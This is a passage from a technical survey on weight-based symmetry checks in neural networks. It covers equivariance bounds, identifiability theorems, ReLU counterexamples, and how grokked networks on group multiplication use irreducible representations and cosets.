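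Berndt and Stühmer give the corresponding bound for any number of layers. It is the sum of the layers' errors, each multiplied by the most that all the other layers can stretch their inputs. Their proof uses a product rule that is exact only when the later layers are linear, but the subtract-and-add step above covers the nonlinear case. The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as networks get deeper. If each of ten layers can stretch a vector threefold, the bound multiplies each layer's error by nearly 20,000.

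The bound also works in only one direction, so a large residual does not imply that the output is asymmetric. The original distance network has a first-layer residual of 100% when tested with the wrong hidden action from the previous section, yet its output is perfectly symmetric.

There is some evidence that weight errors and output errors are correlated in practice. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) measured both during the training of EScAIP, a network that predicts the forces on atoms. The deviation of the final linear layer's weights from their mean had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of the loss due to equivariance error, and a rank correlation of 0.99. However, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, so a comparison across separately trained networks would be a harder test.

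## When an equivariant network must have equivariant layers

The bound at the end of the previous section implies that if every layer nearly satisfies its symmetry equation, the output nearly has the symmetry. A failed check counts against a circuit only if the converse also holds, meaning that a network with a symmetric output must have symmetric layers. The converse isn't obvious, because two layers might each break the symmetry in ways that cancel.

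Intuitively, a network that lost the symmetry halfway through could hardly recover it by the end. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) makes this precise for arbitrary functions. Suppose that applying $\phi$ and then $\psi$ is equivariant. If we treat two hidden states as the same whenever $\psi$ sends them to the same output, the group acts on the merged states, and both $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equivariant under this action. But the merged states need not form a vector space, so the action need not be given by matrices, which a weight check requires.

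### Which hidden actions a nonlinearity permits

The matrix also has to be compatible with the nonlinearity $\sigma$. Suppose a group element acts on the hidden layer by a matrix $A$ before the nonlinearity and by $B$ after it. The nonlinearity is equivariant only if

$$\sigma(Av) = B\,\sigma(v) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey and colleagues proved that ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling. They showed that if $A$ and $B$ are invertible, they must also be equal. Bökman and Kahl give an elementary proof that substitutes three vectors for $v$. Let $e_k$ be the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

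1. Put $v = -e_k$. The right side is zero, so $\text{ReLU}(-Ae_k) = 0$, and column $k$ of $A$ has no negative entries.
2. Put $v = e_k$. Since column $k$ has no negative entries, the left side is $Ae_k$, and the right side is $Be_k$. So $A = B$.
3. Suppose some row of $A$ has two positive entries, $p$ in position $k$ and $q$ in position $l$. Put $v = p\,e_l - q\,e_k$. In that row, the left side is $\text{ReLU}(qp - pq) = 0$. But $\text{ReLU}(v) = p\,e_l$, so the right side is $pq$, which is positive. This is a contradiction.

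Each row therefore has at most one positive entry, and because $A$ is invertible, each row and column has exactly one. Bökman and Kahl show that if $\text{ReLU}(Av + a) = B\,\text{ReLU}(v) + b$ for every $v$, then $a$ and $b$ must both be zero, so allowing offsets doesn't add any possibilities.

This rules out the turn by 120 degrees in the earlier triangle example, because its matrix has negative entries.

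Other nonlinearities permit different actions. Since $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$, a tanh layer also allows sign flips. With $\sigma(t) = t^2$, tripling a neuron's input multiplies its output by nine, so $A$ and $B$ differ, and the analyst has to use $A$ for the weights going into the layer and $B$ for the weights coming out. Shahverdi and colleagues give the permitted actions for the common cases:

| Nonlinearity | Permitted hidden actions |
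|---|---|
| ReLU | Reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | Reorder neurons |
| Tanh | Reorder neurons and flip their signs |
| A family of sigmoidal functions | Reorder neurons |
| Powers $t^m$ | Reorder neurons and rescale them by any nonzero factors |
| None (linear layers) | Any invertible matrix |
| Attention | Reorder heads and apply any invertible matrix to each head's output |

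### Two layers with invertible weights

For some small networks, the restriction on hidden actions is enough to prove the converse. Bökman and Kahl prove that if $f(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x)$ is equivariant and both weight matrices are square and invertible, then both layers are equivariant too.

Equivariance of $f$ means that

$$W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x).$$

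Write $v = W_1x$. Because $W_1$ is invertible, $v$ can be any vector. Multiplying by $W_2^{-1}$ on the left gives $\text{ReLU}(Av) = B\,\text{ReLU}(v)$ with

$$A = W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g)W_1^{-1}, \qquad B = W_2^{-1}\rho_{\text{out}}(g)W_2.$$

So $A$ and $B$ are the same matrix, which only reorders and rescales neurons. Rearranging the two definitions gives $W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g) = AW_1$ and $W_2A = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)W_2$, which are the equations the weight check tests.

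For a network of this kind, if $A = W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g)W_1^{-1}$ isn't a permutation with positive rescaling, the network isn't equivariant to $g$. Some symmetries are impossible whatever the weights, because $A$ has the same trace as $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$, and a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative trace. For example, a 120-degree rotation of the plane has trace $-1$, so no network of this form with two inputs is equivariant to it.

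Invertibility is a strong assumption because it requires as many hidden neurons as inputs and as many outputs as hidden neurons, which few circuits have. The theorem doesn't cover even the two-neuron distance network, since one row of its first matrix is the negative of the other. Bökman and Kahl show separately that if a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, and its output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, then some network of the same size computes the same function and has equivariant layers. This result covers the distance network but is weaker than the theorem, because the network under examination may have different weights from the equivariant one.

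### Unused and duplicate neurons

Bökman and Kahl's simplest counterexample has a single hidden neuron, with $W_1 = (1 \;\; 0)$ and $W_2 = 0$. The output is always zero, so swapping the two inputs doesn't change it. With one neuron, the hidden action of the swap is a single number $c$, and equivariance of the first layer requires $c\,(1 \;\; 0) = (0 \;\; 1)$, which no number satisfies. The network is therefore symmetric even though its first layer isn't equivariant under any hidden action. Replacing $W_1$ with $(0 \;\; 0)$ makes the layer equivariant without changing the network's function.

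Shahverdi and colleagues give a similar example with one working neuron and one unused neuron:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network computes $-2\,\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, which is symmetric, but the row $(2,3)$ isn't. If the swap leaves both hidden neurons in place, the first layer's residual is about 3%. That number means little because the output doesn't depend on the second row. Replacing that row with $(20,0)$ would raise the residual to 50% without changing the function the network computes.

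Duplicate neurons cause a different problem. Suppose the distance network has a third neuron that copies the second, and the two copies share the outgoing weight:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network still outputs the distance between the two numbers. But swapping the inputs turns the first row into the second, and the second and third rows both into the first, which no reordering of the three neurons can do. If the hidden action swaps the first two neurons and leaves the third in place, the residual is 33%.

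An analyst can fix both problems before running the check by removing neurons that don't affect the output and merging neurons whose incoming weights and offsets are positive multiples of each other. Merging the second and third neurons and adding their outgoing weights restores the original distance network.

### From identifiable weights to equivariant layers

The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues extends the converse to networks of any depth. It relies on the weights being identifiable. This means that any other weights that compute the same function can be obtained from them by choosing one permitted matrix for each hidden layer, and that only one such choice works. Each matrix transforms its layer's output, and the next layer undoes the transformation.

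The proof is short. Fix a group element $g$. Multiply the first weight matrix by $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$ on the right and the last one by $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1}$ on the left. The altered network computes

$$\rho_{\text{out}}(g)^{-1} f(\rho_{\text{in}}(g)x),$$

which equals $f(x)$ because $f$ is equivariant. We now have two sets of weights for one function. By identifiability, there are permitted matrices $H_1(g), H_2(g), \dots$ for the hidden layers that turn the original weights into the altered ones. For a nonlinearity such as ReLU or tanh, where the action is the same before and after, this means

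$$W_1\rho_{\text{in}}(g) = H_1(g)W_1, \qquad W_2H_1(g) = H_2(g)W_2,$$

and so on up to the last layer, so every layer is equivariant. It remains to check that the matrices form a representation. Both $H_1(gh)$ and $H_1(g)H_1(h)$ describe the effect of $gh$ on the first hidden layer, and because the choice is unique, they are equal. The same argument works for the later layers.

The proof also restricts the hidden action to matrices that the nonlinearity permits. In a tanh network, for instance, transforming the inputs can only reorder the rows of $W_1$ and flip their signs. The analyst can find the hidden action by matching each transformed row to an original one.

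Weights are not identifiable if the network has unused or duplicate neurons, because those neurons' weights can change without affecting the function. The theorem therefore requires only weak identifiability, meaning the weights come from a smaller network with identifiable weights, embedded in the larger one by adding neurons that do nothing or copy others. This relaxation matters even for architectures in which almost all weights are identifiable, because exactly symmetric weights are such a small subset that all of them could be exceptions.

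An unused neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must all be zero to fit this definition. The network with the unused row $(2,3)$ is not weakly identifiable, but it becomes weakly identifiable if that row is set to zero.

The theorem also requires exact equivariance, which trained networks never have. It does not bound the residual in terms of the output error, and no such bound can hold without further conditions. Suppose the second row in the last example is $(20,0)$ and its outgoing weight is 0.001 instead of 0. The output is still almost symmetric, but the first layer has a residual of 50%. Rescaling each ReLU neuron so that its outgoing weight has size 1 turns the rows into $(2,2)$ and $(0.02,0)$, and the residual drops below 0.01%. This is another reason to put neurons on a common scale before the check.

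Finally, the layers have to be flexible enough. In the basic version of the theorem, the group acts linearly on inputs and outputs, and the first and last layers can absorb any such action into their weights. A variant covers convolutional layers when the group rotates images, and attention layers when it permutes tokens (the units a model divides its input into). The proof doesn't apply to some architectures with built-in symmetry. For example, Deep Sets is designed for unordered inputs, and its constrained linear layers can't absorb arbitrary transformations.

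### Where identifiability is known

For fully connected networks, mathematicians have proved identifiability in the required sense for tanh, a broad family of sigmoidal functions, and powers $t^m$ when $m$ is large relative to the layer widths. They have also proved it for linear networks whose hidden layers all have the same width. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for a broad class of nonlinearities, meaning that every function such a network can compute has at least one weakly identifiable set of weights.

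The conjecture is still open for deep ReLU networks. For attention, it has been proved only for single-head models without the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It is also open for deep networks with softmax attention.

The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With a skip connection, setting a block's weights to zero effectively removes the block, so networks of different effective depths can compute the same function. Language models generally use both softmax attention and skip connections, so if one fails the check, no current theorem implies that its output lacks the symmetry.

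### Bypassing the nonlinearity

One obstacle for ReLU is the identity

$$\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t.$$

For $t = 3$ the left side is $3 - 0 = 3$, and for $t = -2$ it is $0 - 2 = -2$. The identity also holds for GELU, which multiplies $t$ by $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Since $\Phi(t) + \Phi(-t) = 1$, the left side is $t\,\Phi(t) + t\,\Phi(-t) = t$.

Two neurons with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights can therefore pass a number through the layer unchanged. For that number, the linear layers on either side act as a single linear layer, and the restriction to reordering and rescaling no longer applies. Shahverdi and colleagues saw many neurons with opposite incoming weights in a GELU network they trained to reproduce images, a task for which passing the input through unchanged is useful.

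The maximum of two numbers shows how this can mislead a weight check. Since $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \sigma(x_1 - x_2)$, three ReLU neurons can compute it:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \sigma(x_1 - x_2) + \sigma(x_2) - \sigma(-x_2).$$

The function's output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. The rows of the first layer are $(1,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and swapping the inputs turns them into $(-1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. None of the new rows is a positive multiple of an old one, so no permitted hidden action makes the layer equivariant. The best reordering of the neurons still leaves a residual of 25%.

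This network has no unused or duplicate neurons to remove. Different weights would not help either, because no three-neuron ReLU network for the maximum has equivariant layers. This follows from the function's creases, the lines along which its slope changes. A neuron with incoming weights $w$ and no offset makes a crease along the line where $w \cdot x = 0$, unless other neurons with creases on the same line cancel it.

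The maximum has one crease, along $x_1 = x_2$, so at least one neuron must have weights proportional to $(1,-1)$. Equivariance under the swap requires a second neuron with weights of the opposite sign. The third neuron can't make a new crease, so its crease must lie on the same line as the other two (or the neuron must do nothing). But then the output would depend only on $x_1 - x_2$, unlike the maximum. With four neurons, the layers can be equivariant, with weight rows $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The converse can therefore fail for ReLU at a fixed width, and Shahverdi and colleagues caution that the set of permitted actions may have to be larger in such cases.

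For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, there is a way around the problem. Agrawal and Ostrowski proved in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) that rewriting the weights of such a network restores identifiability, so that an invariant network is layerwise equivariant in its new form. Without offsets, a simple version of this idea uses $\sigma(t) = \tfrac12|t| + \tfrac12 t$:

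$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x) = \tfrac12\sum_j a_j\,|w_j \cdot x| + \tfrac12\Big(\sum_j a_jw_j\Big)\cdot x.$$

The first part is even in $x$ and the second is odd, so if the whole function is invariant to a linear group action, each part must be too. Creases along different lines can't cancel, so the group must permute the creases, and therefore the rows $w_j$ up to sign and scale. An analyst can merge rows that lie on the same crease, run the check with sign flips allowed, and test the vector $\sum_j a_jw_j$ separately.

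The three-neuron maximum passes this version. The terms $|x_2|$ and $-|{-x_2}|$ cancel, leaving $\tfrac12|x_1 - x_2|$, and the vector is $(1,-1) + (0,1) - (0,-1) = (1,1)$. Swapping the two inputs leaves both unchanged.

### Deep ReLU networks

In deeper networks, the crease of a second-layer neuron bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, because the slope of the neuron's input changes there. The bends show which crease belongs to the earlier layer, and Rolnick and Kording used them in 2020 to reconstruct a network's weights from its function. According to *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), this method recovers the weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling, if each crease in a layer crosses each crease in the next and some technical assumptions hold.

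The method depends on the creases being visible in the output. Grigsby and colleagues describe several ways weights can go undetected. A neuron may be inactive for every input, like the dead neurons above. Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together, in which case the weight between them can change without affecting the function. Such a weight can break the symmetry of its layer even though both neurons are in use. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that the probability of having no such freedom falls towards 0 with depth and rises towards 1 as width and input dimension grow together.

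They also proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some region of weight space is free of these problems. Phuong and Lampert had shown the same in 2020 for networks whose layers never get wider. The 2020 result didn't cover, for example, networks that widen and then become narrower than the input.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning that any weights close enough to a choice in the set are also identifiable. The number of independent directions in which the weights can change the function is then the number of weights and offsets minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function.

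For weights in this open set, a failed check is conclusive. But a trained network may fall outside the set, and symmetric networks may be especially likely to. For example, the distance network has two neurons on the same crease, which Grillo and Montúfar's generic weights exclude.

Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of weights that aren't identifiable, even though no neuron can be removed from the network without changing its function. Removing unused and duplicate neurons before the check is still sensible, but in a deep ReLU network it doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights are identifiable.

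One can instead test whether particular weights are identifiable. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) derives conditions under which a deep network's outputs on finitely many inputs determine its weights locally (among nearby weights). For networks with one hidden layer, the paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions.

### Weights that are irreps

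In some models, identifiability fixes the form of the weights almost completely. For such models, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues prove in *Harmonics of Learning* (2024) that, under certain conditions, a network invariant to a finite group has the group's irreps as its weights.

The argument is easiest to follow when the order of composition doesn't matter, as for a ring. Suppose a neuron has one complex weight for each position on the ring, and suppose the function determines these weights up to multiplication by a single complex number. If the output is invariant, shifting the inputs by $g$ gives a network with the same function. The shifted weights must therefore be the original ones multiplied by some number $c(g)$. Shifting by $g$ and then by $h$ gives $c(gh) = c(g)c(h)$, so $c$ is a one-dimensional representation, and the neuron's weights are proportional to its values. For the ring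 of three positions, with $\omega = e^{2\pi i/3}$, the possible rows are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & \omega & \omega^2 \\ 1 & \omega^2 & \omega \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the order of composition matters, some irreps have more than one dimension, and the weights contain matrices instead of single numbers.

An analyst can use such weights to identify an unknown group. If the columns are numbered 0, 1 and 2, multiplying column 1 by itself, entry by entry, gives $(1, \omega^2, \omega)$, which is column 2, so $1 + 1 = 2$. Multiplying column 1 by column 2 gives $(1,1,1)$, which is column 0, so $1 + 2 = 0$. Repeating this for every pair recovers the group's full multiplication table. Marchetti and colleagues show that this still works when the network is only approximately invariant, within certain bounds.

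This result is stronger than layerwise equivariance, but it applies to fewer models. An ordinary ReLU network can respect a symmetry by exchanging neurons, in which case a single row need not be an irrep. For example, two neurons with rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respect the swap of their two inputs, but the swap turns each row into the other, not into a multiple of itself.

### Networks that are symmetric only on their data

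All these theorems assume that the network respects the symmetry on every input. Training only rewards correct answers on inputs that occur in the data, and a small network may do better by breaking the symmetry on other inputs. Elesedy and Zaidi asked whether a network without equivariant layers could ever outperform one with them on an equivariant task, and Bökman and Kahl give two examples where it does.

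In the first example, a network with a single hidden ReLU neuron and no offsets has to approximate $|x|$, and positive and negative inputs are equally likely. The target is invariant to changing the sign of $x$. ReLU allows this sign change to act on a single hidden neuron only by leaving its value unchanged, so an equivariant first layer must have weight zero, and the network always outputs zero. The asymmetric network $\sigma(x)$ equals $|x|$ for positive $x$ and outputs zero for negative $x$, so its expected error is half that of the zero network. A second hidden neuron removes this advantage, because the equivariant network $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$ equals $|x|$ everywhere.

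The other example is closer to real image recognition. Suppose a network has to distinguish two classes of images. Each class has its own shape, and every image contains its class's shape in both the original and mirrored orientations. A convolutional network with one filter (a small grid of weights that it applies at every position) only needs to detect the shape in one orientation. Flipping one of these images doesn't change the network's output. An equivariant layer with one filter would need that filter to be mirror-symmetric, and such a filter can't detect the shape as well.

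The asymmetric filter correctly fails the weight check, because flipping an image that contains the shape only once would change the output. But such images never occur in the data. Bökman and Kahl suggest that something similar could happen in larger networks, because image classifiers often rely on texture, and a texture such as an elephant's skin usually appears in several orientations within one photograph. A network with limited capacity may do better to recognise several textures in one orientation each than one texture in every orientation.

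## Networks trained on group multiplication: which irreps the weights contain

A network learning the multiplication table of a finite group receives two group elements $x$ and $y$ and must output their product $xy$. For $S_5$, the group of permutations of five objects, there are 14,400 pairs, so researchers can check every answer. They also know the symmetry of the task exactly, because it follows from the rules of multiplication.

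Researchers usually train a small network on part of the group's multiplication table and test it on the rest. The network first memorises the training pairs and gets most of the others wrong. Many thousands of steps later, it starts to get nearly all of them right, a delayed generalisation called grokking. Most of the weights described below come from networks that have reached this stage.

### Neurons as functions on the group

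With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the score of answer $z$ is

$$f(x,y)_z = \sum_j w_j(z)\,\sigma\big(u_j(x) + v_j(y)\big).$$

Here $u_j(x)$ is the weight from the first input to neuron $j$, $v_j(y)$ is the weight from the second input, and $w_j(z)$ is the weight from the neuron to answer $z$. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains networks of this form. Other networks first pass each input through an embedding, a matrix with one learned list of numbers per group element, but multiplying the embedding by the next weight matrix gives the same equation. Each neuron therefore has three lists of weights. Each list has one entry per group element, so it is a function on the group.

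Multiplying $x$ on the left by $g$ and $y$ on the right by $h$ turns the product $xy$ into $gxyh$. If a network respects this symmetry, the score of $gzh$ on the new inputs equals the score of $z$ on the old ones. Setting $g = x^{-1}$ and $h = y^{-1}$ shows that the score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, a property known as bi-equivariance. The product also stays the same if we replace $x$ by $xk^{-1}$ and $y$ by $ky$. For $S_5$, this replacement only relabels the objects that $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ permutes, so if the network respects this symmetry too, the score depends only on the cycle lengths of $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, as in the lookup table with two-sided symmetry. The 1,728,000 scores are then determined by 7 free numbers.

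To see which irreps the weights contain, we split each list into isotypic blocks. In the space of functions on a group, an irrep of dimension $d$ has a block of dimension $d^2$. The part of $u$ in that block is

$$(P_\rho u)(x) = \frac{d}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \chi_\rho(g^{-1}x)\,u(g),$$

where $\chi_\rho(g)$ is the trace of $\rho(g)$, called the character of the irrep. (If an irrep is complex, we add the projection for its conjugate.) For the ring of three positions, the weights $(5,2,2)$ split into the constant part $(3,3,3)$ and the part $(2,-1,-1)$ in the plane. Their squared norms are 27 and 6, so the line holds 82% of the total and the plane 18%. Random weights would have a third in the line and two thirds in the plane, in proportion to the blocks' dimensions.

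These shares describe which irreps the weights contain. Unlike the symmetry residual, they don't test whether the layer is equivariant. An intertwiner can have weight in every block, and a matrix with all its weight in one block can still violate the symmetry badly.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 is multiplication in the group of rotations of a ring with 113 positions. The group's irreps correspond to frequencies. At frequency $k$, adding 1 rotates a plane by the angle $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the corresponding block consists of all linear combinations of $\cos(\omega_k x)$ and $\sin(\omega_k x)$. There are 56 such blocks, plus the one-dimensional space of constant functions.

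In 2023, Nanda and co-authors worked out how a trained network does this addition. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) summarises the result, the embeddings contain the cosines and sines of $\omega_k x$ and $\omega_k y$ for certain key frequencies. The hidden neurons contain the cosine and sine of $\omega_k(x+y)$, and the score of $z$ is a sum of terms $\cos(\omega_k(x+y-z))$. Each term is largest at the correct answer. At frequency 1 alone, the neighbouring answers score 99.8% as high as the correct one, but a wrong answer that scores nearly as high at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

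Brook reproduced the concentration in a first interpretability project, posted on LessWrong without peer review. After the network generalised, three of the 56 blocks held 94% of the embedding's squared norm, each with 14 to 23 times the share expected by chance. While the network was still memorising, the blocks held nearly equal shares. Removing any one of the three blocks from the embedding raised the test loss by at least 9, to a level far worse than guessing, while removing any other block raised it by at most 0.05.

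### Two of the seven irreps of $S_5$

On a ring, the complex irreps are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues asked what happens in groups whose irreps are larger matrices, and proposed a general version of the algorithm:

1. The embeddings turn $x$ and $y$ into the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives $\rho(xy)$.
3. The output weights compute the character $\chi_\rho(xyz^{-1})$ as the score of $z$.

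A character is largest at the identity, and $xyz^{-1}$ is the identity when $z = xy$, so the correct answer always gets the top score. For some irreps, other answers tie with it. The sign irrep, for example, is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and $-1$ for the others, so it only narrows the answer down to half the group.

In their main network, trained on $S_5$, nearly all the weights lay in two blocks, one for the sign irrep and one for the standard irrep. The standard irrep has four dimensions because it acts by permuting the entries of lists of five numbers that sum to zero. The table gives each block's share of the squared norm.

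| | Random weights | First embedding | Second embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.8% | 6.95% | 6.95% | 9.58% |
| Standard | 13.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| All other irreps | 85.8% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.96% |

Each of the three matrices could have had rank 120, but Chughtai and colleagues report a rank of 17, with 1 from the sign block and 16 from the standard block. For the unembedding (the matrix of output weights), this ignores the last 6%, which was probably noise, since removing it lowered the loss by 12%. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 used only the standard irrep, 7 used only the sign irrep, and 2 were always inactive.

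Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups, four times each. The groups were the cyclic groups of order 113 and 118, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, $S_5$, $S_6$, and the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. In the networks with one hidden layer, the irreps that contributed to the scores accounted for at least 99% of both embeddings and 93% to 99% of the unembedding, averaged over runs. In transformers, they accounted for at least 94% of the embedding.

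These percentages should be compared with the share of random weights that would fall in the same irreps, which grows with the number of irreps a network uses. Sign and standard together would hold 14% of random weights, so a share of 100% is far above what chance would give. If a network on $S_5$ used every nontrivial irrep except the six-dimensional one, those irreps would already hold 69% of random weights.

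### Neurons that are constant on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$. They concluded instead that the network works out which cosets contain the product, without ever multiplying matrices.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation is on the right, the five cosets of the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place sort the 120 permutations by which object they send to position 1.

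A typical neuron uses the five values $a = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$. Its weight for $x$ is $a_i$, where $i$ is the object that $x$ sends to position 1. Its weight for $y$ is $-a_j$, where $j$ is the position to which $y$ sends object 5. The product $xy$ applies $y$ first, so it sends object 5 to $j$ and then to wherever $x$ sends $j$. The two weights cancel exactly when $i = j$, which is also exactly when $xy$ sends object 5 to position 1.

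After ReLU, the neuron is active only when $a_i > a_j$. When it is active, no answer that sends 5 to 1 can be correct, and the output weights can lower the scores of those answers. A second neuron with the opposite weights is active when $a_i < a_j$. The sum of the two is $|a_i - a_j|$, which is zero only when the product sends 5 to 1. There are 25 combinations of an object and a position, and knowing whether the product sends the object to the position in each one identifies the permutation.

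To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's weights vary within the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

$$C_H(u) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \operatorname{Var}\big[u|_{gH}\big]}{\operatorname{Var}[u]}.$$

The numerator sums the variances within the cosets, so the ratio is 0 if $u$ is constant on each coset. For random weights the ratio is about 2 or more, unless $H$ is the whole group or contains only the identity. One neuron's ratio for a subgroup of order 20 fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to below 0.00001 after 130,000. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ and all 1,455 of $S_6$ for the best match to each neuron. Across 228 trained networks, more than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority had a ratio below 0.000001.

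This is a weight symmetry check for single neurons. A function $u$ is constant on the cosets $gH$ exactly when $u(xh) = u(x)$ for every $h$ in $H$, so the ratio measures how far a neuron is from being invariant under the subgroup $H$. Computing the ratio requires no forward passes, because multiplying the weight matrices gives $u$ directly.

### Why both accounts fit the same weights

The example neuron lies entirely in the standard block. Its weights for $x$ depend only on which object goes to position 1, so five numbers determine them. Any list of five numbers is the sum of a constant list, which belongs to the trivial irrep, and a list that sums to zero, which belongs to the standard irrep. Here the constant is zero because $4 + 2 + 0 - 2 - 4 = 0$. A network made of such neurons would have the same concentration that Chughtai and colleagues found.

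The scores don't distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose a network counts how many objects $xy$ and $z$ send to the same position, which is the number of these cosets they share. This equals the number of objects that $xyz^{-1}$ leaves in place, and hence the trace of its $5 \times 5$ permutation matrix. That matrix splits into the trivial and standard irreps, so the count is

$$1 + \chi_{\text{standard}}(xyz^{-1}).$$

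Counting cosets and computing characters give the same scores up to a constant. Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign and standard characters explained 84.8% of the variance of their network's scores. But if a network fully respects the task's symmetry, its scores depend only on cycle lengths, and every function that depends only on cycle lengths is a weighted sum of characters. The correlation with characters is therefore evidence that the output is symmetric, but weak evidence about how the network computes it.

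Even the hidden layer can be read in two ways, as containing the matrices of the standard irrep or as containing facts of the form "$xy$ sends $i$ to $j$". Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard irrep's matrices $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden activations by changing coordinates, with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. But the 25 facts are the entries of the permutation matrix of $xy$, so a hidden layer that contains them also contains the standard irrep's matrix in different coordinates.

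But the coset account is more specific. The standard block has 16 dimensions, and most functions in it aren't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. The matrix-multiplication account doesn't explain why trained neurons would be constant on such cosets. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%. For neurons whose subgroups fix different objects, the correlation was about zero, although many of these neurons use the same irrep. Neurons for one type of subgroup, of order 10, used either of the two five-dimensional irreps, depending on the run.

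For $S_5$ and $S_6$, the weights and Stander and colleagues' interventions on running networks both support the coset explanation. The two teams agree on which irrep blocks the weights occupy.

### Two groups with the same characters

Brook's main experiment tried to distinguish between the accounts using two groups with the same character table, the dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The dicyclic group has a different structure, with only one subgroup of order two compared with the dihedral group's 53. Each group has 25 two-dimensional irreps. All 25 can be written as real matrices in the dihedral group, but 13 are quaternionic in the dicyclic group, which means that their characters are real but no choice of coordinates makes their matrices real.

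Brook trained a one-layer transformer on each group with 138 random seeds. The clearest difference was in training, where the dihedral networks generalised on 129 seeds, after an average of about 22,000 passes through the training data, and the dicyclic networks on 112, after about 40,000. The gap may depend on network size, since it nearly vanished in a few runs with a model four times as wide.

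On the 105 seeds where both networks generalised, Brook used a linear classifier to predict the product's coset from the network's activations. For both groups, the classifier was no more accurate than the network's main irreps would allow on their own. Brook concludes that the coset account has no advantage over an account based on irreps.

That conclusion is too strong, because both accounts predict a difference of zero. Functions that are constant on cosets lie in the blocks of particular irreps, so if a network used cosets, its main irreps would contain the coset information too. The classifier also tested only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. In $S_5$, most of the subgroups in the coset account aren't normal, and neither are the 52 reflection subgroups of the dihedral group.

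A second measurement did differ between the groups. Brook fitted the scores with all the entries of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$, then with only the trace, and took the difference in explained variance. This difference averaged 0.063 for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group ($p = 0.0019$), the opposite of what Brook had predicted. Stefanou's earlier write-up of the project, *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, had reported no significant difference on 27 matched seeds. The later result loses significance without the ten dihedral seeds with the largest values.

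This gap is more naturally read as a measure of how much the output breaks the task's symmetry, though Brook treats it as a sign that the network uses more of the matrix than its trace. If the scores fully respected the symmetry, they would be sums of characters and the gap would be zero. The matrix-multiplication algorithm would also give a gap of zero, since its scores are traces. Read this way, the gap doesn't favour either account.

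The dicyclic group does allow a sharper test that uses only the weights. It has a single element $t$ of order two, so every subgroup of even order contains $t$. In every non-quaternionic irrep, $t$ acts as the identity, so a network needs a quaternionic irrep to distinguish $x$ from $tx$. In a quaternionic irrep, $t$ acts as $-1$, so a neuron whose weights lie in one has opposite weights for $x$ and $tx$. Unless those weights are all zero, they can't be constant on the cosets of a subgroup that contains $t$.

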